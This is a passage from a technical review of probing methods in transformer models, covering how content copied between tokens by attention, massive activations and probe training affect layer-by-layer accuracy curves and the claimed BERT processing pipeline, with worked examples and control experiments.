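Each case makes up half of the examples, so overall accuracy falls to 75 percent. The size of the loss depends strongly on c:

| Strength of the import, c | Accuracy when z agrees | Accuracy when z disagrees | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 92.0% |
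| 1 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 100.0% | 2.3% | 51.1% |

These figures are for a fixed readout, whose weights stay the same when imported content appears. Examples include a probe trained on short sentences and then applied to long ones, and the model's own later layers, whose weights don't change after training.

### When retraining helps

Most layer-wise probing trains a new probe for each layer, on states that already contain the import. Such a probe can choose its direction. Write the state as

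h = y·u + z·v + noise

where u and v are directions of length 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A probe with weights w has the score (w·u)·y + (w·v)·z + noise. If u and v are at right angles, the choice w = u makes the second term zero, and accuracy is back at 97.7 percent. The irrelevant content is still in the state at full strength, but it does no harm. Irrelevant content is therefore not harmful as such.

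Retraining helps less when the directions are close together. At an angle of 30 degrees, a readout along u gets 80 percent right. A probe that cancels z completely gets only 84 percent, because cancelling z also removes half of the signal from y. The best linear probe leaves some of z in the score and reaches about 89 percent. Ju and colleagues proposed that overlapping directions explain why irrelevant passages made a password harder for their probes to find.

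If u and v are the same direction and the two features are equally strong, no probe can do better than 75 percent, because an example with y = 1 and z = −1 has the same state as one with y = −1 and z = 1, apart from noise. A stronger import can lower a nonlinear probe's accuracy less. With c = 2, the four combinations of y and z are far enough apart for such a probe to get about 97 percent right, while the best single cut-off gets 74 percent, much as with the object's number in the two-noun example.

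Small datasets can also lower a probe's accuracy on new data, even when the directions are separate. In a sample of 100 examples, a feature unrelated to the label will match it in about 50, give or take 5. Among 1,000 such features, the best match will typically agree with the label in about 66 examples. A probe can fit the sample better by using that feature, but then it loses accuracy on new data. This is likely with only a few hundred examples, because hidden states have thousands of entries and mix in content from many tokens.

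Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use other features even when the label's own features separate the two classes perfectly. Their proof covers probes that maximize the margin, which is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. It assumes that the label's features and the other features occupy separate entries of the state. Under these conditions, the probe gives weight to the other features if they agree with the label on the examples closest to the boundary.

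Four training examples are enough to show why. Each pair gives the label's own feature first and the imported feature second:

- Positive examples: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- Negative examples: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

A probe that uses only the first feature classifies all four examples correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally does so with a margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Yet the second, imported feature agrees with the label in only two of the four examples, which is no better than chance. The equally weighted probe gives a new positive example (1, −1) a score of zero and so cannot classify it, while a probe on the first feature alone would classify it correctly.

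Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression, the most common probe, approaches the maximum-margin solution if trained long enough on linearly separable data. Data are almost always linearly separable when the state has more entries than there are training examples. Checking that z is balanced across the whole dataset is therefore not always enough.

### Competing letters in a memory task

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) offers the best test of the difference between a fixed readout and a retrained probe. Gong tested 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on N-back, a working memory task from psychology. The model reads a list of letters and decides for each one whether it matches the letter N places earlier. Like people, the models did worse as N grew. They were most often wrong about lures, which are letters that match an earlier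 letter slightly more or less than N places back. At N = 2, they answered "match" to a median of 79 percent of lures one position off, but to 4 percent of other non-matching letters.

These errors may occur because attention is spread too widely to pick out the right letter, or because the heads attend to the right letter but the content of other letters interferes with the decision. When a model missed a true match, its most important heads had attended to the wrong place in only 7 to 16 percent of cases, depending on N. This favours the second explanation, although when a model mistook a lure for a match, the heads had mostly attended to the lure.

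Gong then intervened on both. He measured performance by d′, the distance between the model's average preference for "match" on matching and non-matching letters, divided by the spread of those preferences. In the score model with an independent z, this is

d′ = 2s / √(c² + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With the earlier values, d′ is 4 without the import and 1.8 with it, and removing half of the import brings it back to 2.8. The paper's own version adds a term to the numerator for distractors that are correlated with the answer. Lures need this term because they occur only on non-matches and push the score towards "match".

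| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the letter content of all earlier letters except the target | +0.60 |
| Remove a random subspace of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the target's letter content | −1.54 |

Removing distractor content improved performance in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. It lowered false alarms from 20–30 percent to about 10 percent and hardly changed the share of true matches that the models found. The comparison with sharpening seems fair, even though sharpening acted on three heads and the removal acted at every layer. When Gong changed the sharpness of all heads at once, sharper attention was the best setting in only 2 of 30 cases, and slightly flatter attention was best in most of the others.

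Gong trained linear probes to tell matches from lures in the state of the current letter, and measured their accuracy as the chance that a random match gets a higher score than a random lure. At N = 2, the models' own answers scored 0.63 on this measure, where 0.5 is guessing, and the probes scored 1.00 at the best layer. The probes also correctly classified 95 percent of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. The distractors present in the states therefore impaired the models' fixed readout but had almost no effect on a retrained probe.

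The study supports the idea that interference occurs inside language models, but it gives no reason to think that interference lowers the scores of ordinary probes. It covers only one artificial task, in which the probes had plenty of training data. The removal requires knowing the target letter in advance, so it can test the explanation but can't be used to improve a model.

A similar pattern appears when one of the examples in a prompt is wrong. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) had models infer a rule, such as an unknown arithmetic operation, from a few worked examples. Corrupting one example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81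 percent of the time.

Linear probes found both the correct and the corrupted rule in the states, most prominently in early-to-middle layers, but the model began to favour particular answers only in late layers. A probe for the corrupted rule would therefore have succeeded at a layer where the model had not yet settled on a rule, and its success would be weak evidence of the model's final answer. Switching off a small number of heads improved performance by more than 10 percent.

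### Image patches that describe the whole image

In vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image, imported content raises some probe scores and appears to lower others at the same position. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, about 2 percent of patch tokens end up with vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. In the 40-layer version, these outliers emerge around layer 15. They tend to occur in patches that look like their neighbours, such as plain background.

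The researchers probed outliers and ordinary patches for local properties, which concern the patch itself, and for the subject of the whole image:

| What the probe predicts from a single patch token | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Type of aircraft in the image (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
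| Type of car in the image (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet category of the image (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |

A patch of empty sky doesn't show the make of an aircraft, so nearly all of the 79.1 percent accuracy must come from content that attention heads brought in. Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image, discarding the local information.

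Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, to the input and retraining the models removed the outliers. In DINOv2, a linear probe for labelling the regions of an image improved from 46.6 to 47.9, and a method for finding objects from patch features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one dataset. The same object-finding method got slightly worse with OpenCLIP, another vision model. The DINOv2 gains suggest that giving global content its own tokens makes local content easier to read.

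*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) later revised part of this account by tracing the outliers to a small set of neurons that write very large values into certain tokens. Attention heads are still needed to bring in the global information, but they evidently don't cause the vectors' unusual length. The study also found that adding a register to an already trained model works about as well as training with registers from the start. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises the possibility that, with registers, the model's summary of an image loses its connection with the patches, which would make it harder to tell where in the image something is.

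Which tokens count as outliers depends partly on the definition. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2 percent of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so it finds outliers in every model, whether or not those tokens behave unusually. Developers still use registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), for example, adds them to each image in a sequence and uses them to exchange information between images.

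### Large activations as a rival explanation

A low probe score can also come from the way the probe was trained. Some language models develop massive activations, in which a few entries of the hidden state become far larger than the rest. Kim and colleagues found that these can ruin a linear probe even when the hidden state loses no information. They compared two versions of a Qwen model with about a billion parameters, one of which had learned gates that keep these activations small. At each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the next token.

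After one pass over the training data, probes on the ordinary model did much worse in layers 8 to 28 than probes on the gated one, and worse even than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. On a layer-wise plot, the model would appear to lose the information at layer 8. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers standardized the states by subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A smaller gap remained in layers 8 to 17, but it vanished when they left out the first token, where the activations are largest. Training the probes for five passes with smaller steps also closed most of it.

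Standardizing the states changes how easily a linear probe trains, but not which functions it can compute. If a probe gives the standardized entry h_k the weight w_k, a probe on the raw states can produce the same output with the weight w_k/σ_k and a different constant, where σ_k is the entry's standard deviation.

A single very large entry makes a probe harder to train with plain gradient descent. If one entry is 100 times as large as the others, the loss has 10,000 times as much curvature along its weight. The steps must be small enough to keep that weight from overshooting, but steps that small barely move the other weights. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the probe will have learned very little from the other entries, which contain most of the information.

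Massive activations don't have to come from other tokens. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) traced them in an ungated model to the output of the sixth layer's feed-forward network, which receives only the state of its own position. The residual stream then carries them through the later layers. A researcher who saw probe accuracy collapse from that layer on might blame attention heads for importing irrelevant content, when in fact the feed-forward network had produced activations so large that the probe's training problem was badly scaled.

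The same doubt applies to the outlier patches in vision models, whose vectors are also unusually long. Darcet and colleagues appear to have trained one position probe for all patches, of which only about 2 percent were outliers, so the probe had few examples of how outliers store their position. Some of the drop from 41.7 to 22.8 percent could therefore reflect the outliers' different scale or format. Standardizing the states and training a separate probe on outliers would show how much.

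Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because there is evidence from an experiment without a probe that local content can be hidden. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* used the neurons it had identified to move outliers onto chosen parts of an image. It tested this on typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object so that the model misclassifies it. Moving the outliers onto the word improved robustness to these attacks by 43 percent, which suggests that making those patches outliers kept their local content from influencing the model's answer.

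## What imported content does to layer-by-layer curves

Imported content also makes layers harder to compare, because a curve can rise at the layer where a property reaches the probed token rather than the layer where the model computes it.

### Why one token can gain information

By the data-processing inequality, the states of all positions taken together can only keep or lose information about a property as depth increases. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) cites critics who doubt that probing makes sense at all, because BERT cannot add linguistic information to its input.

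The limit is looser for a single position i, which can draw on other positions. If H_l stands for the states of all positions after layer l and Y for the property that the probe predicts, the only guarantee is

I(h(i, l+1); Y) ≤ I(H_l; Y)

The right-hand side is the information in the whole layer, which can be far more than position i contained. Only attention heads bring in content from other positions, so any growth in the total information at one token comes from them.

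A rise in probe accuracy at one token has three possible explanations:

- Arrival: the property was already readable at another token, and a head copied it to this one.
- Re-encoding: this token's state already held the property, and the layer put it into a form that the probe can use.
- Computation: the layer worked out the property from ingredients that did not settle it separately.

### A six-layer example

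Suppose a causal model with six layers reads "The lawyers questioned the judge" and many similar sentences. Linear probes predict whether the subject is singular or plural, with these made-up accuracies in percent:

| Probed token | Layer 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lawyers" | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| "questioned" | 50 | 50 | 52 | 70 | 94 | 97 | 97 |

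A researcher who probed only the verb might conclude that the model determines the subject's number in layers 3 and 4. The noun's curve rules that out, because a linear probe can already read the number from the noun's embedding. Further tests would help to tell the three explanations apart:

| Test | Arrival | Re-encoding | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probe on other tokens, below the rise | Succeeds at the source token | Can succeed or fail | Fails at every token |
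| Stronger probe on the verb, below the rise | Fails | Succeeds | Fails unless the ingredients are already there |
| Stop the verb from reading other tokens during the rise | The curve stays flat | The curve still rises | The curve still rises if the ingredients are already there |

The flat curve at "lawyers" makes it natural to conclude that grammatical number reached the verb in layers 3 and 4, but does not prove it. Number could have reached the verb in layer 1 in a form that a linear probe cannot use, and layers 3 and 4 could then have re-encoded it. The model may also convert what it copies. Lasri's team found that BERT encodes number in separate subspaces for nouns and verbs, so in that case the model does more than copy.

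A probe that receives the states of all positions side by side would give less misleading results. Its curve would stay at about 99 percent at every layer, because the noun's state is always among its inputs. If we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore normalization, a head's output is a linear function of the states it reads, so a linear probe on all those states could already read anything the head makes linearly readable. An increase in that probe's score would have to come from the feed-forward networks, from normalization or from the way attention weights vary with the text.

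### Usable information

The total information at a token poorly predicts what a probe will find there. Under the injectivity theorem, the last token's state in a causal model already determines every property of the text, but probe accuracy at that token can still rise for many layers.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the general definition of usable information, which Ju's team applied with linear probes. It allows any family V of predictors of Y from an input X:

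H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x, and ∅ is an empty input. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since the best value may be approached but not reached.) The family V must allow a predictor to ignore its input. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals ordinary mutual information.

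The true value of I_V is never negative, because a predictor can always ignore X, but some of Ju's estimates from small samples are negative. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of such estimates. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of V.

Processing can increase usable information. Xu's team gives the example of a message encrypted with a public key. Anyone with unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and decrypted messages have the same mutual information with any label. But a reader with ordinary abilities can predict the label only from the decrypted message. Xu's team describes this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) explains more carefully that the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

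The same thing can happen inside a transformer. Suppose the property is whether the subject and object of "The lawyers questioned the judge" have the same number. Write s for the subject's number and o for the object's, each +1 for plural and −1 for singular, equally likely and independent. At first the state of "judge" holds only o, which provides no information about whether the two match. In layer 3 a head brings in s, so the state now holds (s, o). In layer 4 the feed-forward network adds a new coordinate,

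ReLU(s + o) + ReLU(−s − o) − 1

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is +1 when the numbers match and −1 when they differ.

| Stage at "judge" | Total information | Usable by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| After the head brings in s | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| After the feed-forward network combines s and o | 1 bit | 1 bit |

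After layer 3, the matching cases (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The best logistic regression therefore gives each answer a probability of one half. A nonlinear probe could already solve the task at layer 3 by combining the two values itself, so its curve would rise one layer before the linear probe's on the same hidden states.

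The example also shows that the distinction between re-encoding and computation can depend on the probe. Layer 4 appears to compute the answer when measured with a linear probe, but a nonlinear probe can recover the answer from earlier layers, so by that measure layer 4 only re-encodes it. Content arriving from other tokens differs from both because it increases the total information at the token, but a curve of usable information does not distinguish this increase from those caused by re-encoding or computation.

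### The pipeline in BERT

The most influential layer-by-layer result is the finding of Tenney and colleagues that BERT seems to follow the order of a traditional language-processing system, in which separate programs handle grammar first and meaning later. They used two summary numbers. For the first, they trained a probe on a weighted mixture of all layers and let it learn the weights:

h(i) = γ · Σ_l s(l) · h(i, l)

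The weights s(l) are positive and sum to one, and γ is a learned scale. The center of gravity is the average layer index under these weights, Σ_l l · s(l).

For the other number, they trained a series of probes, each with access to layer l and all layers below it. Writing Δ(l) for the improvement when layer l becomes available, the expected layer is

Σ_l l · Δ(l) / Σ_l Δ(l)

where l starts at 1, so whatever the embeddings already achieve does not count. The resulting order runs from part of speech to coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). *What's so special about BERT's layers?* found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one.

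Neither measure can distinguish information that attention brings to a token from information the model computes. Applying the second formula to the verb's accuracies in the six-layer example gives an expected layer of 3.6, although the model never has to compute the noun's grammatical number. For "lawyers", the formula gives 0/0 because the curve has no gains to average.

The tasks also differ in how much context they need. At layer 0, the probes on BERT-base already got 89 percent of part-of-speech tags right, so context has little to add. Coreference depends on the relation between two expressions that may be far apart. Ordering tasks by how much outside content they need could look much like ordering them from grammar to meaning.

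Tenney's team noted that for many tasks the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large's 24, and attributed this to shortcuts that let a probe guess easy cases. They also saw scores drop when the probe was given the last one or two layers, even though it still had access to all the earlier ones. They attributed the drop to the probe overfitting to distracting features that a new layer can add. Content from other tokens could be one source of such features, but the team did not examine where they came from.

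### Distance and spread

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, tested whether the length of text that a prediction has to span could be an alternative explanation for the order. They measured this length as the distance between the words in two-word tasks and as the length of the phrase in single-phrase tasks. They repeated the expected-layer analysis on BERT-base for seven tasks, leaving out part-of-speech tagging. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations between entities, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

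Length could even reverse a comparison. Within every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But if all the entity examples spanned 3 to 5 tokens and all the dependency examples spanned 9 or more, dependencies had the higher expected layer. By varying the mix of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks. That share is small enough to show that the tasks still differ in depth, but 196 rankings are far too many to support a single pipeline.

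This fits the arrival explanation fairly well. In Brunner's measurements, tokens more than ten positions away had their greatest influence in BERT's deeper layers, although distance does not have to cause a delay, since a head can read a distant token in a single layer. However, long examples may also be harder, and the study did not intervene on attention.

Niu and colleagues found that, across Tenney's eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with the supposed pipeline order (r = 0.93), but the center of gravity correlated only weakly (r = 0.32, not statistically significant for eight tasks). They also found that tasks later in the order had improvements spread more evenly over the layers (r = −0.87 between a task's place in the order and how concentrated its improvements were).

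A task can have a high expected layer just because its improvement is spread over many layers. If all 24 layers improved a task equally, its expected layer would be 12.5. For every task, the largest improvement came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came in the first layer. The semantic tasks therefore have higher expected layers mainly because their improvements continue into later layers.

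Niu's team then built GridLoc, a probe that takes every token at every layer of BERT-base as input and learns how much weight to give each. They trained it on ten sentence-level tasks with 20 random seeds. The most heavily weighted layers varied with the sentence, the seed and the length of training, but the most heavily weighted tokens were much more stable. To classify a sentence's tense, the probe gave most weight to the verb or its ending. To classify the subject's number, it gave most weight to the subject or its plural ending. Both patterns usually held at every layer.

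That resembles the flat curve at "lawyers" in the made-up example. Klafka and Ettinger's probes showed that copies of the subject's number exist elsewhere in BERT, but a probe that can learn which token to read gains little from them. If the number is readable at the subject in every layer, a rising curve at another token is more likely to reflect the number arriving from elsewhere. However, learned weights show only which token a probe relied on most. Tree depth (how deeply a sentence's grammatical structure is nested) was also an exception, since the probes relied on different kinds of words at different layers.

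### Where accuracy rises fastest

A curve's peak is the layer at which the most usable information is available, which need not be the layer that added most of it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured the improvement from each layer to the next:

gain(l) = accuracy(l) − accuracy(l − 1)

In a second version, the probe receives layers l and l − 1 together, so the gain does not shrink when layer l has dropped information that layer l − 1 held. To compare tasks, negative gains are set to zero, and each layer's gain is then divided by the sum of the gains over all layers.

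They tested seven BERT models, each for a different language, on two pairs of tasks. The first pair was part-of-speech tagging for words with their most frequent tag and for words with a less frequent one, as when "book" is a verb. The second was finding a word's parent in the grammatical tree (the word it depends on) and its grandparent. They expected the second task in each pair to need deeper layers. The averages over the seven models, with gains from the second version, were:

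| Task | Layer of highest accuracy | Layer of largest gain | Share of total gain in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less frequent tag | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Less frequent tags belong in much higher layers than frequent ones when judged by their peaks, but in lower layers when judged by the largest gain. The expected order of parents and grandparents does not appear in the largest gains, though it holds on average in the shares of the first three layers.

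Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the features that help the probe most are surprisingly shallow, because the biggest improvement tends to come at the first opportunity to use context. The arrival of information from neighbouring words explains this well. A probe on the embedding of "book" can only guess the word's usual tag. After layer 1, the state may also contain some information about a neighbouring "to", and the probe, a network with 64 hidden units, can learn that "to" before "book" suggests a verb. Such a gain would show that the neighbour's identity had arrived, but the probe would be doing part of the grammatical analysis itself.

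The experiments did not test whether this happens. The results also vary between models. For less frequent tags, layer 1 provided 55 percent of the total gain in the Finnish model but 3 percent in the Turkish one. The measure is also based on the assumption that gains build up from layer to layer, and it does not count losses.

### Prompting as a probe

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, replaced the external classifier with the language model. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 144 attention heads. To get the part of speech of "brand" in a sentence, they gave the model the sentence, a separator, the word "brand" and an end marker, and took the most probable label as the answer. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a prefix, a series of artificial token vectors placed before the text.

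They compared this method with logistic regression and a two-layer network, both trained on hidden states in the usual way. The tasks were part of speech, constituents, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. Prompting was the most accurate on all five. They repeated the tests on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, and added a control task in which every distinct word received a random tag. The accuracies for part of speech and for the control task, in percent, were:

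| Probe | Part of speech, trained model | Part of speech, random model | Control task, trained model | Control task, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Two-layer network | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Always the most common tag | 12.6 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

On the random model, prompting did hardly better than always giving the most common tag, while the standard probes still learned a good deal. On the trained model, prompting had the highest control-task accuracy of the three probes, which researchers often take as a sign that a probe is learning the task by itself. That accuracy collapsed on the random model, while the standard probes' control-task accuracy fell by less. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

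Prompting also depends on the attention heads in a way that a standard probe does not. The model answers at the end marker, so heads must carry the relevant content there from the sentence. Random heads are unlikely to do that usefully, which may partly explain why prompting failed on the random model.

To find where the model handles each task, Li's team removed attention heads while training the prefix, keeping the 96 of 144 that served the task best. They then computed the center of gravity of the surviving heads, and compared it with the centers of gravity for the two standard probes. From lowest to highest, the orders were:

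- Two-layer network: part of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entities, coreference.
- Prompting: semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities, part of speech.

The first order is close to Tenney's. In the second, part of speech is at the top instead of the bottom. Logistic regression produced a third order, with three of the other four tasks below part of speech.

The contradiction shows that the order depends on the method, but it does not prove leakage. With the two-layer network, the center of gravity describes which layers' hidden states help an external probe, while with prompting it describes which heads the model needs to deliver an answer at the end of the prompt. Both could be right even if irrelevant content affected neither. Keeping two thirds of the heads also limits how much the tasks can differ, because the center of gravity must lie between 4.5 (all heads in layers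 1 to 8) and 8.5 (all heads in layers 5 to 12), and any two tasks must share at least 48 heads.

Li's team also asked whether GPT-2 needs these properties to predict text. For each task they removed the 96 essential heads, kept the other 48, and measured the model's loss on Wikipedia articles, where higher is worse:

| Heads left in the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| All 144 | 3.42 |
| 48 chosen at random | 6.94 |
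| 48 not essential for semantic roles | 7.04 |
| 48 not essential for constituents | 7.17 |
| 48 not essential for part of speech | 7.21 |
| 48 not essential for coreference | 7.39 |
| 48 not essential for entities | 7.64 |

Removing two thirds of the heads at random raised the loss by 3.52. Removing the essential heads instead always raised it further, by between 0.10 and 0.70, so most of the damage comes from how many heads are removed rather than which ones. Ranking the properties by this added loss also gives a different order from ranking them by probing accuracy, where part of speech came first. Li's team adds that the removed heads may have carried information other than the property in question.

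### Layer-wise readings of newer models

Recent work is more cautious about the pipeline. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of analogies, cites Niu's team for the view that reported layer effects may be artefacts of token position and training. It also cites evidence that grammatical features are spread across GPT-2's layers.

Penn, who helped write Niu's critique, has since reported evidence, without using a probe, that grammar appears in earlier layers than meaning. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) tests whether the direction of one token's vector predicts the lengths of the others. A token is a repelling magnet if vectors that point the same way as its own tend to be short, and an attracting magnet if they tend to be long. In the early layers of BERT, GPT-2 and small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the repelling magnets were mostly function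 words such as "the" and "was".

They also fine-tuned BERT for several tasks and replaced the strong magnets with zeros. Removing the early repelling magnets lowered part-of-speech accuracy from 91 percent to below 10 but did little harm to the semantic tasks, while removing the late attracting ones harmed the semantic tasks and had little effect on part-of-speech tagging. The tasks may explain part of this contrast, since a tagger has to label "the" and a sentiment classifier can often ignore it. The lengths and angles of vectors also don't show which token their content came from, so the method doesn't make it easier to tell whether information was computed at a layer or arrived from another token.

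In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. They found that the best of a layer's intermediate vectors to probe varies with depth. For language models, a good fixed choice was the normalized state between the attention heads and the feed-forward network, at 60 percent of the model's depth. On average, it achieved 86 percent of the improvement over the final layer's output that the best combination of layer and module offered.

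Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors of all ordinary tokens before probing, so they didn't have to choose one to probe, but copying between tokens still affects the curve. If one noun among 50 tokens holds its grammatical number as +1 or −1 and the rest hold nothing, the average is only ±0.02. If heads copy this value to the other 49 tokens at a strength of 0.7, the average rises to about ±0.71. The noun's number becomes much easier to read against noise, although the model has computed nothing new about it.

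Probing inside a layer could help show whether a gain in probe performance comes from information arriving from other tokens, although the study did not use it for that purpose. A researcher could probe the same token before the attention step, after it, and after the feed-forward network. A gain during the feed-forward step cannot come from newly arrived information, because that network reads only the token's own state. A gain during the attention step is more ambiguous, since a head can also read the token's own previous state and re-encode it.

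## Controls that change the data or the probe

Some controls can rule out several explanations for a probe's score without intervening in the model's computation. They change the input text, the token being probed, or the probe and its training data. Most need only extra runs of the unmodified model.

### Baselines that leave out the model's layers

The easiest control is to train the same kind of probe on a static embedding of the probed word, such as its GloVe vector or the model's layer-0 embedding, with the same labels and data split. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the hidden state, the word's identity is enough to explain the result. Klafka and Ettinger used this check to confirm that a verb alone does not indicate its subject's number. If the hidden-state probe does better, context has helped, either because the model analysed the sentence or because an attention head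 copied information from a neighbouring word.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, turned the worry about copying into what they call the context-only hypothesis: the probe uses nothing but the identities of neighbouring words. They trained probes to name a word's neighbours from its BERT-base state, choosing among 8,282 words. At layer 0, accuracy was only 6 to 12 percent. The best results from higher layers were:

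| Word to name | Best accuracy | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3% | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2% | 2 |
| Two words away | 24.2% | 6 |
| Three words away | 14.7% | 5 |

A part-of-speech probe could get much of its accuracy from this information. Kunz and Kuhlmann suggest that it may also explain the apparent pipeline in BERT. Probes for tasks that depend on adjacent words would do best in low layers, where those words are easiest to recover, and probes for tasks that need a wider context would do best in middle layers.

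A static embedding contains no information about the neighbouring words in a sentence, so beating it does not refute the context-only hypothesis. A stronger baseline gives the probe the neighbours' static embeddings without passing them through the model's layers. Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, probed BERT-base for the class of a word in its sentence, such as whether "Apple" is an organization or a food. One of their baselines averaged the static embeddings of all the tokens in the sentence. BERT's first layer did slightly worse than this average, and its top layer beat it by 0.16 in F1 (maximum 1). A state that only matches the average may hold no more than a mixture of the sentence's words, and even one that beats it could just be a better record of the same words, for example one that preserves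 their order.

The baseline should have as many dimensions as the hidden state. ELMo's word embeddings have 512 dimensions and its later layers have 1,024. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled the length of each embedding by appending a copy of it, the embeddings overtook ELMo's first contextual layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples, although the copy added no information.

For properties of a whole text, the equivalent baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had a Qwen model split biographies containing a deliberately wrong year into separate claims, then used linear probes to distinguish claims that restored the true year from claims that copied the wrong one. A separate model that checked each claim against the biography for contradictions had an AUC of 0.998 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while the probe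 had 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at the last layer. Yen notes that the labels can almost be read off the text by construction, so the comparison shows that the task is easy, not that the probe is weak. A high probe score here therefore gives little evidence about the model's internal workings.

### Runs without context

In a no-context run, the model processes the probed word alone, and the researcher trains and tests a probe on the resulting states. When Feng and colleagues did this with BERT and Llama, accuracy on probes for another word's animacy fell to chance. If a probe for a word's own property does just as well without context, the word alone can explain the original score. A drop in accuracy is ambiguous because removing the context removes the model's legitimate use of it along with any leakage.

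Zhao and colleagues ran a graded version, giving BERT between 0 and 32 words on each side of the probed word. The first few words produced most of the improvement. In "The Azande speak Zande", the probe failed to label "Zande" as a language when BERT was given the word alone, but succeeded with two words on each side, including "speak". As with "toronto" and "playoffs", BERT may have used "speak" to interpret "Zande", or the probe may have made the inference itself from a trace of "speak". The graded run shows how far away the helpful words are, but not which explanation is right.

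A word on its own is also an unusual input, so the model may handle it badly. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 properties of words, mostly human ratings such as concreteness or emotional tone. They obtained each word's state in three ways: from the word alone, from the fixed question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and as an average over 50 random sentences containing the word. The average gave the best results and the word alone the worst. Results also peaked at later layers with the word alone, and the differences between the three methods were about as large as those between models.

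The fixed question has the same wording for every word and cannot supply clues that distinguish "table" from "justice", so the improvement over the bare word must come from better processing of the word itself. A drop in a no-context run can therefore overstate the role of imported content, and a fixed, neutral sentence is a fairer control than a bare word.

Averaging a word's representation over many sentences is a weaker safeguard. If an imported feature is +1 or −1 at random in each sentence, its average over 50 sentences typically has a magnitude of about 0.14. But content that regularly accompanies the word does not average out. A word with a pleasant meaning may often appear in pleasant sentences, and a probe for emotional tone could use the tone of those sentences.

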